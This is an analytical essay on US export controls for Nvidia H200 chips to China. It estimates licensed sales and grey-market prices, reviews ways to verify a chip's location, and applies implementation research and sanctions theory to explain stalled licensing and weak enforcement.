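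Server makers could also own the chips. Most Nvidia customers seem to buy servers assembled by other companies, and under the headquarters rule a chip sold to a Taiwanese assembler counts as a Taiwanese sale. Kress did not say whether the $2.4 billion follows that rule. If it does, the true number of chips could be much higher. But the licenses name the Chinese buyers, so Nvidia would have known where the chips were going, and investors could fairly have complained if the figure left out most of its licensed China business.

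The 600,000 figure may be an error. It is close to the most that Nvidia can have had approved in May, so Reuters' two sources may have mistaken the number of chips approved or ordered for the number in storage. The stock might also include H200s that intermediaries had bought elsewhere without a license, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because 450,000 such chips would be two-thirds of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved by the end of 2025.

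Error is the most likely explanation, followed by ownership by server makers. On current evidence, a reasonable estimate is that Nvidia sold 80,000 to 150,000 licensed chips to China, with some chance that the total is several times higher.

The lower number also changes where the H200 concession appears to have failed. If Nvidia sold about 129,000 chips and "several" Chinese companies received 10,000 each, then between a quarter and three-quarters of the chips had entered the mainland, depending on whether "several" means three companies or ten. The larger loss would have come earlier, since BIS had approved 272,000 to 580,000 chips by May and customers bought only about 129,000. Chinese import limits could still be the cause, since a company without permission to import has little reason to order.

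### What the tripled price implies

The late-October asking price for a server with eight H200s was 6 million yuan, or about $107,000 per chip at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. A year earlier the price was about $36,000 per chip, almost the same as the $35,000 that Epoch AI found in public listings for H100 servers. Buyers on the unofficial market therefore went from paying almost no premium to paying about three times the normal price.

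The increase shows that mainland supply fell far short of demand, which fits the small number of official deliveries. It does not show that supply shrank, because Chinese companies also needed more computing power in 2026. The increase is also evidence against the report of a huge stock in Hong Kong, or at least against the idea that the stock was about to cross the border. Buyers who expected 600,000 chips to arrive soon would have had good reason to wait.

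EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out that the price was a seller's quote, with no confirmed sale behind it. The article also gives a more solid figure. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete eight-chip H100 server costs about 38 percent more than its chips. With that markup, the university's price implies a server price of about 4.8 million yuan:

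437,350 × 8 × 1.38 ≈ 4.8 million yuan

The quote was therefore somewhat high, but not wildly so. The university's record does not confirm delivery either.

Relative prices can help separate the effects of American and Chinese policy. Sellers in China asked more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, over three times the price of an H200 server. Outside China, a Blackwell chip costs about 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as an H200. If the quoted servers hold the same number of chips, Blackwell chips were scarcer relative to H200s in China than elsewhere. The American ban on Blackwell sales probably explains the difference, since Chinese limits on H200 imports should have narrowed the gap.

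### What the public cannot see

The US government could probably settle the Hong Kong question from its own files. Every licensed H200 must pass through an American laboratory before export, and exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves the United States. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all read these filings, but the government does not publish them.

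The Export Control Reform Act also keeps license files confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that publication is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committee can demand the files, but the committee may publish them only if it finds that keeping them secret would harm the national interest.

Since August 2025, the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act has also required the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on license applications and on checks of how buyers use the goods. The reports cover only buyers that are in China or another embargoed country and are on the Entity List or a list of military users, so they omit a buyer on neither list, however many chips it receives. They are confidential apart from aggregate statistics. BIS could tell outsiders far more,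 without identifying any company, by publishing quarterly totals of licensed chips shipped to each country.

### Would location checks give better data?

Several proposals would use the chips themselves to provide evidence of their location. The best known is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and Congress had not passed by late October 2026. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular location checks, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

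The leading method of checking a chip's location measures how quickly the chip replies to a signal. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 150 kilometers between the server and the chip. If a chip that should be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometers away. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because network traffic can also cause delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its chips can already collect the necessary data.

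Researchers mostly favor signal timing. Jacob Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed five categories of methods, and only physical inspections and signal timing met their requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an interview, Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise said his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective and also recommend short-notice requests that a buyer send back a randomly chosen chip. They give checks of export documents a low rating because smugglers can forge the documents.

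Physical inspections have failed before. In the Super Micro case, the dummy servers allegedly carried the serial numbers of machines already in China, and one defendant allegedly impersonated a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors can detect dummy servers by switching them on. But BIS has few inspectors, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027 would fully close its resource gap. They suggest accrediting private auditors, but no system for doing so exists yet.

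Signal timing would be most useful for chips running in data centers in Malaysia or Singapore. It would have revealed nothing about the reported stock in Hong Kong, because boxed chips are switched off and can't respond to a signal. Even a running chip in Hong Kong would be hard to distinguish from one in Shenzhen, about 30 kilometers away, because the timing difference of 0.2 milliseconds is smaller than ordinary network delays. For chips in transit, US authorities have used a simpler method. They secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

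For the licensed H200s, which BIS allows in China but not for military users, location matters less than who uses them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that this policy creates enforcement challenges. Remote use raises the same difficulty, because a check could confirm that a chip is still in Johor without revealing that its user is in Beijing, and the November 2026 rule depends on the user. To address this, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate the method as only moderately effective, and no one yet uses it to verify compliance with export controls.

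## What does implementation research say about stalled decisions?

Delivery data can show that a policy stalled but seldom why. Since the early 1970s, scholars of politics and public administration have studied the causes in a field called implementation research. The field's founding book, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), is about a program of the Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs. In 1966 the department's Economic Development Administration announced about $23 million in public works and business loans for Oakland, California, meant to create some 3,000 jobs. Three years later the agency had spent only a small part of the money, and few of the jobs existed.

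Nobody had set out to stop the program. Congress had provided the money, and the city and the main employers had agreed to the plan. But the plan then needed many smaller agreements on matters such as building designs, cost overruns and hiring, and the offices involved had other priorities, legal doubts or no reason to hurry.

### The arithmetic of many agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the Oakland public works needed. Each was a clearance point, a step at which someone must agree or act before a policy can go forward. If the agreements are independent and equally likely, the chance that all succeed is the chance of one, multiplied by itself 70 times:

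0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.03

A program can therefore be likely to fail even when each agreement it needs is almost certain. If each agreement has a 95 percent chance, a program that needs 14 of them has less than a 50 percent chance of getting them all.

On these figures hardly any large program should succeed, yet many do. Elinor Bowen addressed this paradox in 1982. She pointed out that people who want a program do not give up at the first refusal. Suppose they can try each step twice, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. At 95 percent, a step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing all 70 steps rises from 3 percent to 84 percent:

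0.9975⁷⁰ ≈ 0.84

| Chance of each agreement | All 70 succeed, one attempt each | All 70 succeed, two attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |
| 80% | Less than 0.0001% | 6% |

Bowen also considered other tactics. Supporters can bundle agreements so that one decision settles several. If each of ten bundles had a 95 percent chance of success, all ten would succeed 60 percent of the time. Supporters can also get easy agreements first and use them to persuade the rest, or shrink the policy so that it needs fewer agreements.

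The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has both combined the agreements that exports require and split them up. In July 2026, according to its *News and Updates*, BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without individual licenses, replacing a long series of decisions with one. In August 2025, it had done the reverse to a few foreign chipmakers with factories in China, telling them to apply for licenses to import American equipment that they had been importing under a standing approval.

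The reworked calculation is weak because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That may be true if an official was on leave or a form was incomplete, but an office that refused because the policy conflicts with its own goals will probably refuse again. If second attempts succeed only one time in five, the chance of clearing each step rises only from 95 to 96 percent, and the chance of clearing all 70 is about 6 percent.

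*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found that the original result depends on its assumptions and that the probabilities have no empirical basis. The calculation also treats a program as either a complete success or a complete failure, but the H200 concession was neither, since some chips arrived.

For chip exports, the difficulty of the hardest step matters more than the number of steps. The H200 had to pass about ten. If each had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of passing all ten would be about 60 percent. If one of them, such as Chinese import permission, had only a 10 percent chance, the overall chance would fall to about 6 percent.

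### Who decides what a policy becomes?

Later scholars asked which conditions and which people make implementation fail. *United in Diversity?* (Giumelli, Geelhoed and colleagues, 2022) divides this work into two traditions. Top-down research starts from the central decision and attributes failure to unclear provisions and scarce resources. Bottom-up research starts from the officials who apply a policy and examines how they use their discretion.

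The best-known top-down account, by Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian (1979), lists five conditions for a policy to achieve its legal goals. The table applies them to the H200 concession and the November 2026 remote-access rule.

| Condition | H200 concession | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| A sound theory of how the policy will change behavior | Weak: it relied on Chinese companies being free to import | Fairly strong: operators abroad want American chips |
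| Clear legal text, with enough authority to carry it out | Clear text, but no authority over Chinese customs | Clear threshold, with vaguer terms around it |
| Skilled and committed leaders in the agency | BIS's head publicly backed it | Uncertain, since other parts of the government wrote it |
| Lasting support from interest groups, legislators or the president | The president and Nvidia in favor, critics in Congress against | Critics in Congress wanted tighter controls; operators may lose customers |
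| No rival policy or change in conditions that undercuts it | China's support for its own chipmakers undercut it | Trade talks with China could undercut it |

The concession met only the conditions that American officials could control. The remote-access rule rests on a better theory, but its sponsor is less certain. The Washington Examiner reported on 13 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". Treasury could help write the new rule, but it will still depend on Commerce to apply it.

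Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic bottom-up work. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have more cases than they can handle well and rules that do not settle every case. They cope by developing routines for deciding whom to serve first, what to ask and when to say no. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy, because they determine what the public gets.

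Licensing officers have similar discretion. They can stop the 90-day clock on an application by sending the applicant a question. They also help decide how strict the H200 rule is when they judge whether a Chinese cloud company screens its customers well enough.

At BIS, however, senior officials seem to have taken over much of this discretion. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, reports that Under Secretary Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. His predecessors rarely handled individual applications, and the regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, so spending five minutes on each would take over eight hours. A computer system speeds up Kessler's checks, and he doesn't have to look closely at every file, but in Pressman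 and Wildavsky's terms he has added a clearance point to nearly every application.

### Matland's grid

In 1995 Richard Matland proposed a way to tell which of the two traditions applies to a given policy. He sorted policies by ambiguity (how unclear their goals or methods are) and conflict (how incompatible the interests of the organizations involved are). The main influence on the outcome is different for each combination.

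| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Administrative implementation: resources decide (vaccinating against smallpox) | Political implementation: power decides (busing children to desegregate schools) |
| **High ambiguity** | Experimental implementation: local conditions and participants decide (early preschool programs) | Symbolic implementation: the strength of local coalitions decides (community action agencies in the 1960s) |

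The H200 concession fits best under political implementation. The January rule sets numerical limits on performance and volume, so ambiguity is low. Conflict is high because the Chinese government wants H200 buyers to buy from Chinese chipmakers instead. The grid predicts that the outcome will depend on who can compel the others or offer them something they need. BIS could compel exporters but not Chinese customs officers, so deliveries should match what the Chinese government allows, however many licenses BIS grants. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 75,000 or more chips BIS had approved for each.

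The Chinese guidance could also fit the symbolic cell, since it was unwritten and kept changing. In that cell, results should vary with each local actor's influence. But reporters described similar quantities at several companies, which suggests a central ration. This evidence is weak because the quantities are round numbers from unnamed people.

The remote-access rule is harder to place because it falls between the political and symbolic cells. Conflict is high because operators stand to lose Chinese customers and the agency that must enforce the rule did not write it. The rule's threshold is exact, but several of its other terms are ambiguous. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the license requirement depends on an exporter's "knowledge" of a data center's Chinese business. In US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that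 something is highly probable, and exporters will disagree about what counts as highly probable. The exemption for recommender systems adds to the ambiguity.

If the rule belongs in the symbolic cell, compliance will be uneven. Large American cloud companies, which have legal departments and constantly need new chips, will apply for licenses or drop Chinese customers, while smaller operators abroad may read the rule narrowly and wait. If BIS clarifies the vague terms, the rule will move toward the political cell, where power determines the outcome. BIS has an advantage there that it lacked with the H200, because it can refuse operators their next chips.

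The grid has no scale for ambiguity or conflict, so two careful analysts could place the same rule in different cells. It is useful for deciding whether to focus on staff, power or local actors in a given case.

### Does BIS have enough staff?

In Matland's administrative cell, and in top-down research generally, the first explanation to consider for a stalled decision is that the agency lacks the means to carry it out. BIS's staff has fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to TTNews. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the unit that writes rules and handles licenses have left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts have changed hands since the start of 2025, and an office that worked on export controls with allied governments has no staff left.

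Part of the problem is older. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown significantly. Officials blamed this on unpredictable budgets.

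In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $239 million for its defense-related work, about twice the 2024 amount. Congress raised the bureau's overall budget by 23 percent, and TTNews reports that most of the increase will pay for hundreds of new enforcement jobs. Enforcement staff can catch smugglers but do not shorten the queue for licenses.

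License processing times have lengthened, but the timing does not fit the staff departures well. BIS took an average of 38 days to process a license in fiscal year 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the 62 days with the 38 and asked whether reduced staffing was the reason. She left out the 2024 figure, which shows that nearly all of the increase came before the Trump administration took office and before most of the departures.

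The averages can also stay almost unchanged while undecided cases pile up, because BIS calculates them from the applications it has processed. Suppose an agency decides 900 simple applications in 30 days each and leaves 100 difficult ones undecided for 300 days. Its reported average is 30 days, because the 100 undecided applications are not counted.

There are signs that undecided applications piled up at BIS in 2025. BIS processed about 30,500 applications that year. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of processed licenses had fallen by roughly 25 percent, and a person familiar with BIS's operations said that applications had fallen by 15 percent. If both figures are right, and BIS processed as many applications in 2024 as it received, then it received about 34,600 in 2025 and left about 4,000 of them undecided.

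### What two surveys of exporters found

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a quick survey of licensing in July 2026. Zheng (2026) published the results in August in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. The 31 respondents were mostly from the technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare industries.

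- Long review times were the most common complaint, named by 95 percent, and 71 percent had experienced delays in licenses for China.
- Two-thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years.
- More than half (56 percent) said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months.
- Because of delays, 73 percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55 percent to other foreign competitors.
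- For 82 percent, the pending licenses covered goods for which buyers could find a comparable foreign product.

These percentages rest on very few companies. The chart of complaints has 21 answers, so 95 percent is 20 companies. Michigan Public's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) presented the figure as a share of all 31 companies, which is impossible, because 29 of 31 is 94 percent and 30 of 31 is 97 percent. The figures for lost sales all fit a total of 11 answers, which would make 73 percent eight companies and 55 percent six, but they would also fit a total of 22.

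The respondents also have an interest in the result, since the council's members want faster approvals. Companies with bad experiences are more likely to reply, and each company judged for itself whether a rival's product was comparable. The opinion column *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), which largely agrees with the council, advises readers to treat its numbers as "a complaint, not a neutral audit". The survey is good evidence that some companies have waited more than a year, which its sponsor's president has also said publicly, but it is poor evidence of how common such waits are. It covers too many industries to show much about AI chips in particular.

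A second survey, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, is closer to the subject. It also covered 31 companies, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and ran from January to March 2026. More than half reported average reviews of over 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. CSIS recruited the companies through three industry associations and lists the resulting weaknesses, including that dissatisfied companies were probably more eager to take part.

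The median review time was 210 days for the 20 companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the seven that did not. Several respondents thought that BIS held applications for China at the last stage until the bureau's leaders issued policy guidance. Such a wait would point to a decision, or the lack of one, by those leaders, since a staff shortage would also slow the early stages and affect every destination. But reviews for other countries also took far longer than the official average, so staffing may explain part of the delay.

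### Enforcement officers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to check compliance with a chip license after the chip ships. It completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks. The report does not give the number of officers, so it is hard to judge how thorough each check could be. BIS made about one check for every 17 license applications it processed, and the checks also have to cover goods that need no license.

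Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported in 2025 that vacant posts included export control positions in China. GAO's *Export Controls*, an audit of firearms exports, found that staffing gaps, limited training and potentially conflicting duties hampered the Commerce Department's checks on foreign buyers. The department also has to check servers, which are harder to count than firearms.

Sabatier and Mazmanian's emphasis on whether an agency has the means to carry out a policy fits chip diversion well. An agency cannot verify who uses thousands of chips in Johor without staff nearby. A shortage of inspectors explains diversion, but not why licensed H200s failed to enter China.

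### The department's defense

BIS denies that its licensing has broken down. In its annual report, it points out that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit and about the same as the year before, despite a 43-day government shutdown. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the administration had ended the careless approval of sensitive exports. The person familiar with BIS's operations denied that closer control from the top had caused a backlog and described many of those who left as disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked.

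BIS also presents stronger enforcement as evidence of its capacity. It counts 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and about $324 million in penalties, up from $16 million. The rise in penalties overstates the improvement, because a single case, against the software company Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. The rise in indictments is better evidence. Mollenkamp's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines.

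The strongest point in the defense is that some delay is deliberate. BIS granted 16 new licenses to companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, or about five a quarter. By its own count, it granted more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, or about 130 a quarter. An agency that wants to refuse more exports will look slow to exporters. But this does not explain why an applicant with an acceptable sale should wait a year for an answer.

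Nvidia received its first H200 license about two months after it applied, which shows that BIS can move quickly when its leaders want it to. Limited capacity at BIS therefore explains little of the shortfall in deliveries.

Delay will matter more for the remote-access rule, under which BIS must judge data centers around the world case by case. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license. If an operator applied on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and BIS took its official average of 62 days, the answer would come on 20 January. At the median times in the CSIS survey, it would come between early April and mid-June. In that case, many operators would have to drop customers or break the rule while they waited, and BIS would have to decide whether to punish violations that resulted from its own delay.

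### Where the research fits badly

Implementation research grew out of programs like the one in Oakland, whose leaders wanted it to succeed, so it focuses on what got in their way. But a president may get what he wants from a chip announcement, such as progress in trade talks, even if no chips are shipped, and a government can deliberately leave a control unenforced. From the outside, a license application that is waiting for guidance looks the same whether officials are overwhelmed or have privately decided to refuse it. An analyst who starts from this research will tend to mistake deliberate choices for failures.

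Controls also reverse the arithmetic. In a concession, each extra clearance point makes delivery less likely, which is bad for the policy. In a control, a slow license office keeps chips from moving and so helps the policy. The danger for a control lies in the number of ways around it. If smugglers have 20 possible routes and BIS has a 95 percent chance of closing each one, the chance that all 20 stay closed is only about 36 percent:

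0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A foreign government is an unusual kind of clearance point. Nothing obliges China to accept American chips, whereas the offices in Oakland answered to the same laws, depended on some of the same budgets and claimed to share a goal. The closest parallel in this literature is the study by Giumelli and colleagues, who interviewed officials in 21 EU member states about sanctions that the states had adopted together. They found large differences in the maximum penalties and in how each country handled exports, even though EU law obliged all those governments to apply the sanctions.

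Bowen's tactics work only partly on such a government. Persistence may have helped, since Chinese officials moved from near-total refusal in January 2026 to small quotas by July. But early deliveries create no momentum if the aim is to protect domestic chipmakers, because each H200 that arrives takes a sale from them.

A foreign government can become a clearance point even for a control that the US government is free to impose alone. According to TTNews, career staff warned Kessler that the Affiliates Rule would be difficult to carry out. Days after BIS issued it, China announced sweeping limits on access to its rare earth magnets and cited the rule as one reason. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account, including the staff warning. But within about six weeks, BIS had suspended the rule as part of the trade truce. A count of the steps required by US law would have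 left out China's opposition, which stopped the rule.

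## Why would a government announce a control and not enforce it?

The US government suspended the Affiliates Rule after China retaliated because it judged that keeping the rule in force would do the United States too much harm. Political scientists who study economic sanctions have tried to explain choices of this kind. Much of their work on enforcement starts from the fact that a sanction hurts the country that imposes it (the sender) as well as the country it is aimed at (the target). A government may therefore want the credit for announcing a sanction without the harm that comes from enforcing it.

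### The cost to the sender's own companies

In *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, Bapat and Kwon (2014) modeled the problem as a game in which each player acts on what it expects the others to do. A government decides whether to impose a sanction and then whether to enforce it against its own firm, which sells to the target. Enforcement can weaken the firm because foreign competitors can take its customers.

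In the model, sanctions are more likely to succeed when the sender's firm holds a moderate share of the target's market, but governments are likely to impose them only when conditions do not favor success.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose the target spends $100 billion a year on a product, and competitors could replace half of whatever the sender's firm stopped selling. The target would concede if it had to go without at least $20 billion worth, and the sender's government would accept a loss of up to $60 billion to its firm to get that concession.

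| Firm's share of the target's market | Firm's loss if the government enforces | What the target goes without | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $5 billion | The government can afford to enforce, but the target holds out |
| 50% | $50 billion | $25 billion | The government enforces and the target gives way |
| 90% | $90 billion | $45 billion | The government does not enforce and trade continues |

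With these numbers, a sanction works only if the firm's share is between 40 and 60 percent. If the share is 90 percent, the government can still announce a ban, because an unenforced ban does the firm little harm and may satisfy legislators who want action.

A target in the middle row can foresee that the government would enforce the ban, so it has good reason to concede before the ban is imposed. The bans that governments do impose would then come mostly from the other two rows.

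Bapat and Kwon tested the model's implications on the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set, whose original version covers 1971 to 2000. TIES suits the model because it records threats as well as sanctions. The older standard data set, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, starts each case when a government imposes a sanction, so it misses threats that succeeded before any sanction was imposed. Both data sets mostly cover disputes between states in the twentieth century. Early and Cilizoglu (2020) warn in *Economic Sanctions in Flux* that sanctions have since changed a great deal and that some older findings may no longer hold. The model is therefore more useful for identifying whose losses matter than for predicting what will happen to a particular chip rule.

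Enforcement makes a difference. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (2022) examined penalties that the US Treasury's sanctions office imposed on American and foreign violators between 2003 and 2015, and found that they reduced US trade with the sanctioned countries. The study measured American trade, so it does not show how much those countries bought from others instead.

### Saving leverage for later

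A government may also hold back because strict enforcement now would weaken its sanctions later. *The Currency Constraint* (Bapat, Early and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to US penalties against banks. US financial sanctions work because banks around the world need dollars. Each heavy fine gives banks and their customers a reason to settle payments without dollars, and if enough of them do, the threat of losing access to dollars will no longer deter banks.

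Bapat and colleagues therefore expected the US government to enforce more when the dollar was strong relative to the alternatives. US enforcement actions over Iran from 2003 to 2014 and three case studies supported this.

The same caution seems to apply to Iran in 2026. According to OMFIF's *Economic war on Iran will test the limits of US financial power* (2026), the US government has so far avoided penalizing major Chinese banks, although independent Chinese refiners still buy Iranian oil, often without using dollars. But China's imports of that oil fell from a peak of 1.6 million barrels a day earlier in the year to about 534,000 in August, after the United States reinstated its blockade. A government can cause a good deal of harm with other measures without using its most disruptive one.

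For AI chips, Nvidia's hardware and software play the role of the dollar. The US government has leverage because Chinese developers depend on them, but each restriction gives those developers another reason to switch to Huawei. If American officials reason as the bank study suggests, they should be strict only where Chinese alternatives are weak.

US policy roughly fits this pattern. BIS has kept its restrictions on Blackwell chips, which no Chinese product matches, and has relaxed them for the H20 and H200, which face closer competition.

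But the comparison with the dollar does not hold for China. Banks mostly want to go on using dollars, so American restraint keeps them in the system. The Chinese government, however, limited imports of the H200 after BIS had approved its export, and a concession cannot do much to preserve dependence if the target's government is trying to end it.

### Allies, smugglers and countries that profit

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) starts from the puzzle that no statistical study had found sanctions to work better when several countries imposed them together than when one country acted alone. Some studies had even found that the most successful sanctions involved the least cooperation.

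Drezner compared three explanations, using cases from 1914 to 1990:

- **Tough disputes.** Senders might look for allies mainly in disputes where the target will never yield. But cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile countries.
- **Rigid demands.** To win allies, a sender might appeal to a principle, such as respect for borders, and then be unable to compromise. But sanctions linked to such appeals did not last longer than others.
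- **Weak enforcement.** Allies might join and then drop out. This explanation fitted the evidence best. When an international organization backed the sanctions, cooperation went with larger concessions by the target. Without such backing, more cooperation went with smaller concessions than a single country obtained by acting alone.

Drezner then asked whether smugglers or governments were undermining the coalitions. The target's average loss rose from about 1 percent of national income when the sender acted alone to about 3.6 percent when it had significant cooperation. If smuggling were the main problem, extra partners should have added little to that loss. Drezner concluded that the main weakness was governments changing their minds, and that targets held out because they expected this.

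The American grain embargo of 1980 is his main example. After President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan, the other large exporters promised not to take advantage. Within days the Soviet government offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina left the arrangement. Australia and Canada later increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million metric tons that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

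Chip controls differ from this case in two ways. First, no allied country sells a chip comparable to the H200, so none could take over the customers as Argentina did, and the US government relaxed its own restriction before any ally had undercut it. Second, smuggling appears to matter far more than it did in Drezner's cases. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of the computing power in China.

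Drezner's argument bears on how BIS deals with the countries that chips pass through. He doubted that a government imposing sanctions could hold a coalition together by threatening to punish members who leave, because punishment harms that government too, and it may no longer be willing to accept that harm once a member has left. He expected inducements to work better. BIS has tried both approaches. In July 2026 it made exports to the United Arab Emirates easier, and in November it warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. If Drezner is right, the prospect of losing its easier access gives the UAE a stronger reason to police chips than the warning gives the other countries.

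Third countries also have their own reasons to trade with the target of a sanction. According to Wei's *Opening New Doors*, the political scientist Bryan Early found that countries that stand to profit from breaking a sanction do so even when they are allies of the country that imposed it. A sanction creates this profit by removing competitors, so the more strictly the imposing country's firms comply, the more others can earn.

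For AI chips, much of this profit has come from renting chips to Chinese companies, which is mostly lawful. Malaysia and Singapore gain investment and jobs from this business, so Early's finding suggests their governments would choose not to act when some of the chips moved on to China. The evidence is mixed. Malaysia has introduced export permits and seized servers, but the permits don't cover Chinese customers who use the chips remotely.

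Wei adds that some countries help a sanctioned state to gain influence rather than money, and that a government may hold back from sanctions for fear of giving them that chance. In 2018, for example, the Trump administration declined to sanction Saudi Arabia over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, partly because it worried that the kingdom would turn to Russia or China for weapons. A US government could similarly hesitate to deny chips to a Gulf ally that Chinese suppliers want to serve.

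### What would Nvidia's share of the Chinese market predict?

Bapat and Kwon's model can be set against the history of chip controls, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has changed so much. Nvidia dominated the market when the controls began in 2022. By early 2025 the picture had changed. Its H20 revenue of $4.6 billion in the quarter to late April, at roughly $11,000 a chip, implies about 420,000 chips. Each has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed:

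420,000 × 0.15 ≈ 63,000 H100e

Huawei supplied about 530,000 H100e in 2025, or about 130,000 a quarter. If Nvidia and Huawei were the only suppliers, Nvidia had about a third of the market just before the H20 restriction. Its true share was probably higher, because Huawei's output was likely growing through the year and the H20 is better than its arithmetic speed suggests.

Lawful sales then almost stopped. Nvidia had sold perhaps 80,000 to 150,000 licensed H200s by late October 2026. If Huawei had kept up its 2025 pace, it would have supplied the equivalent of about 440,000 H100s in the first ten months of 2026, and Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined supply would be 15 to 25 percent. Any growth in Huawei's output would lower that range.

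| Period | Nvidia's lawful share in China | What the model suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | Dominant | Controls announced but weakly enforced | BIS allowed redesigned chips, restricted some in October 2023, then allowed the H20 |
| Early 2025 | About a third or more | The best chance of an enforced control | BIS blocked the H20 at once, and the administration relented after three months |
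| Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Near zero | Enforcement is cheap but puts little pressure on China | Concessions on the H20 and H200; more indictments for export violations |
| Rest of 2026 | At most 15 to 25 percent | Enforcement is still fairly cheap | More H200 licenses, then the stricter remote-access rule |

Concern about Nvidia's sales fits the early years of the controls fairly well. It would have given the government a reason to write limits that the company could design around, though the October 2023 restrictions show that the government would accept some lost sales.

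The model fits the later years badly. By its logic, US officials had the least to lose from strict controls when Nvidia was selling almost nothing in China, but they offered concessions then. In 2026 Nvidia also could not make enough chips for its other customers, so losing a Chinese sale should have mattered even less.

The model can still work if officials care about the sales a company could win back as well as those it still has. Huang spent months lobbying for the H200 on those grounds. The government also had its own financial interest, since the 25 percent duty would bring in as much as $600 million in a quarter on $2.4 billion of sales. But the adjusted model could explain either strictness or leniency at a low market share, so it no longer predicts much.

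A better explanation is that the losses that mattered most fell on companies that don't sell chips. When China limited exports of rare earth magnets in October 2025, it threatened American manufacturers in other industries. A model that considers only the sanctioned product leaves these manufacturers out. It still holds that governments hold back when enforcement hurts their own companies, but an analyst has to look for those companies in every industry that depends on the target country.

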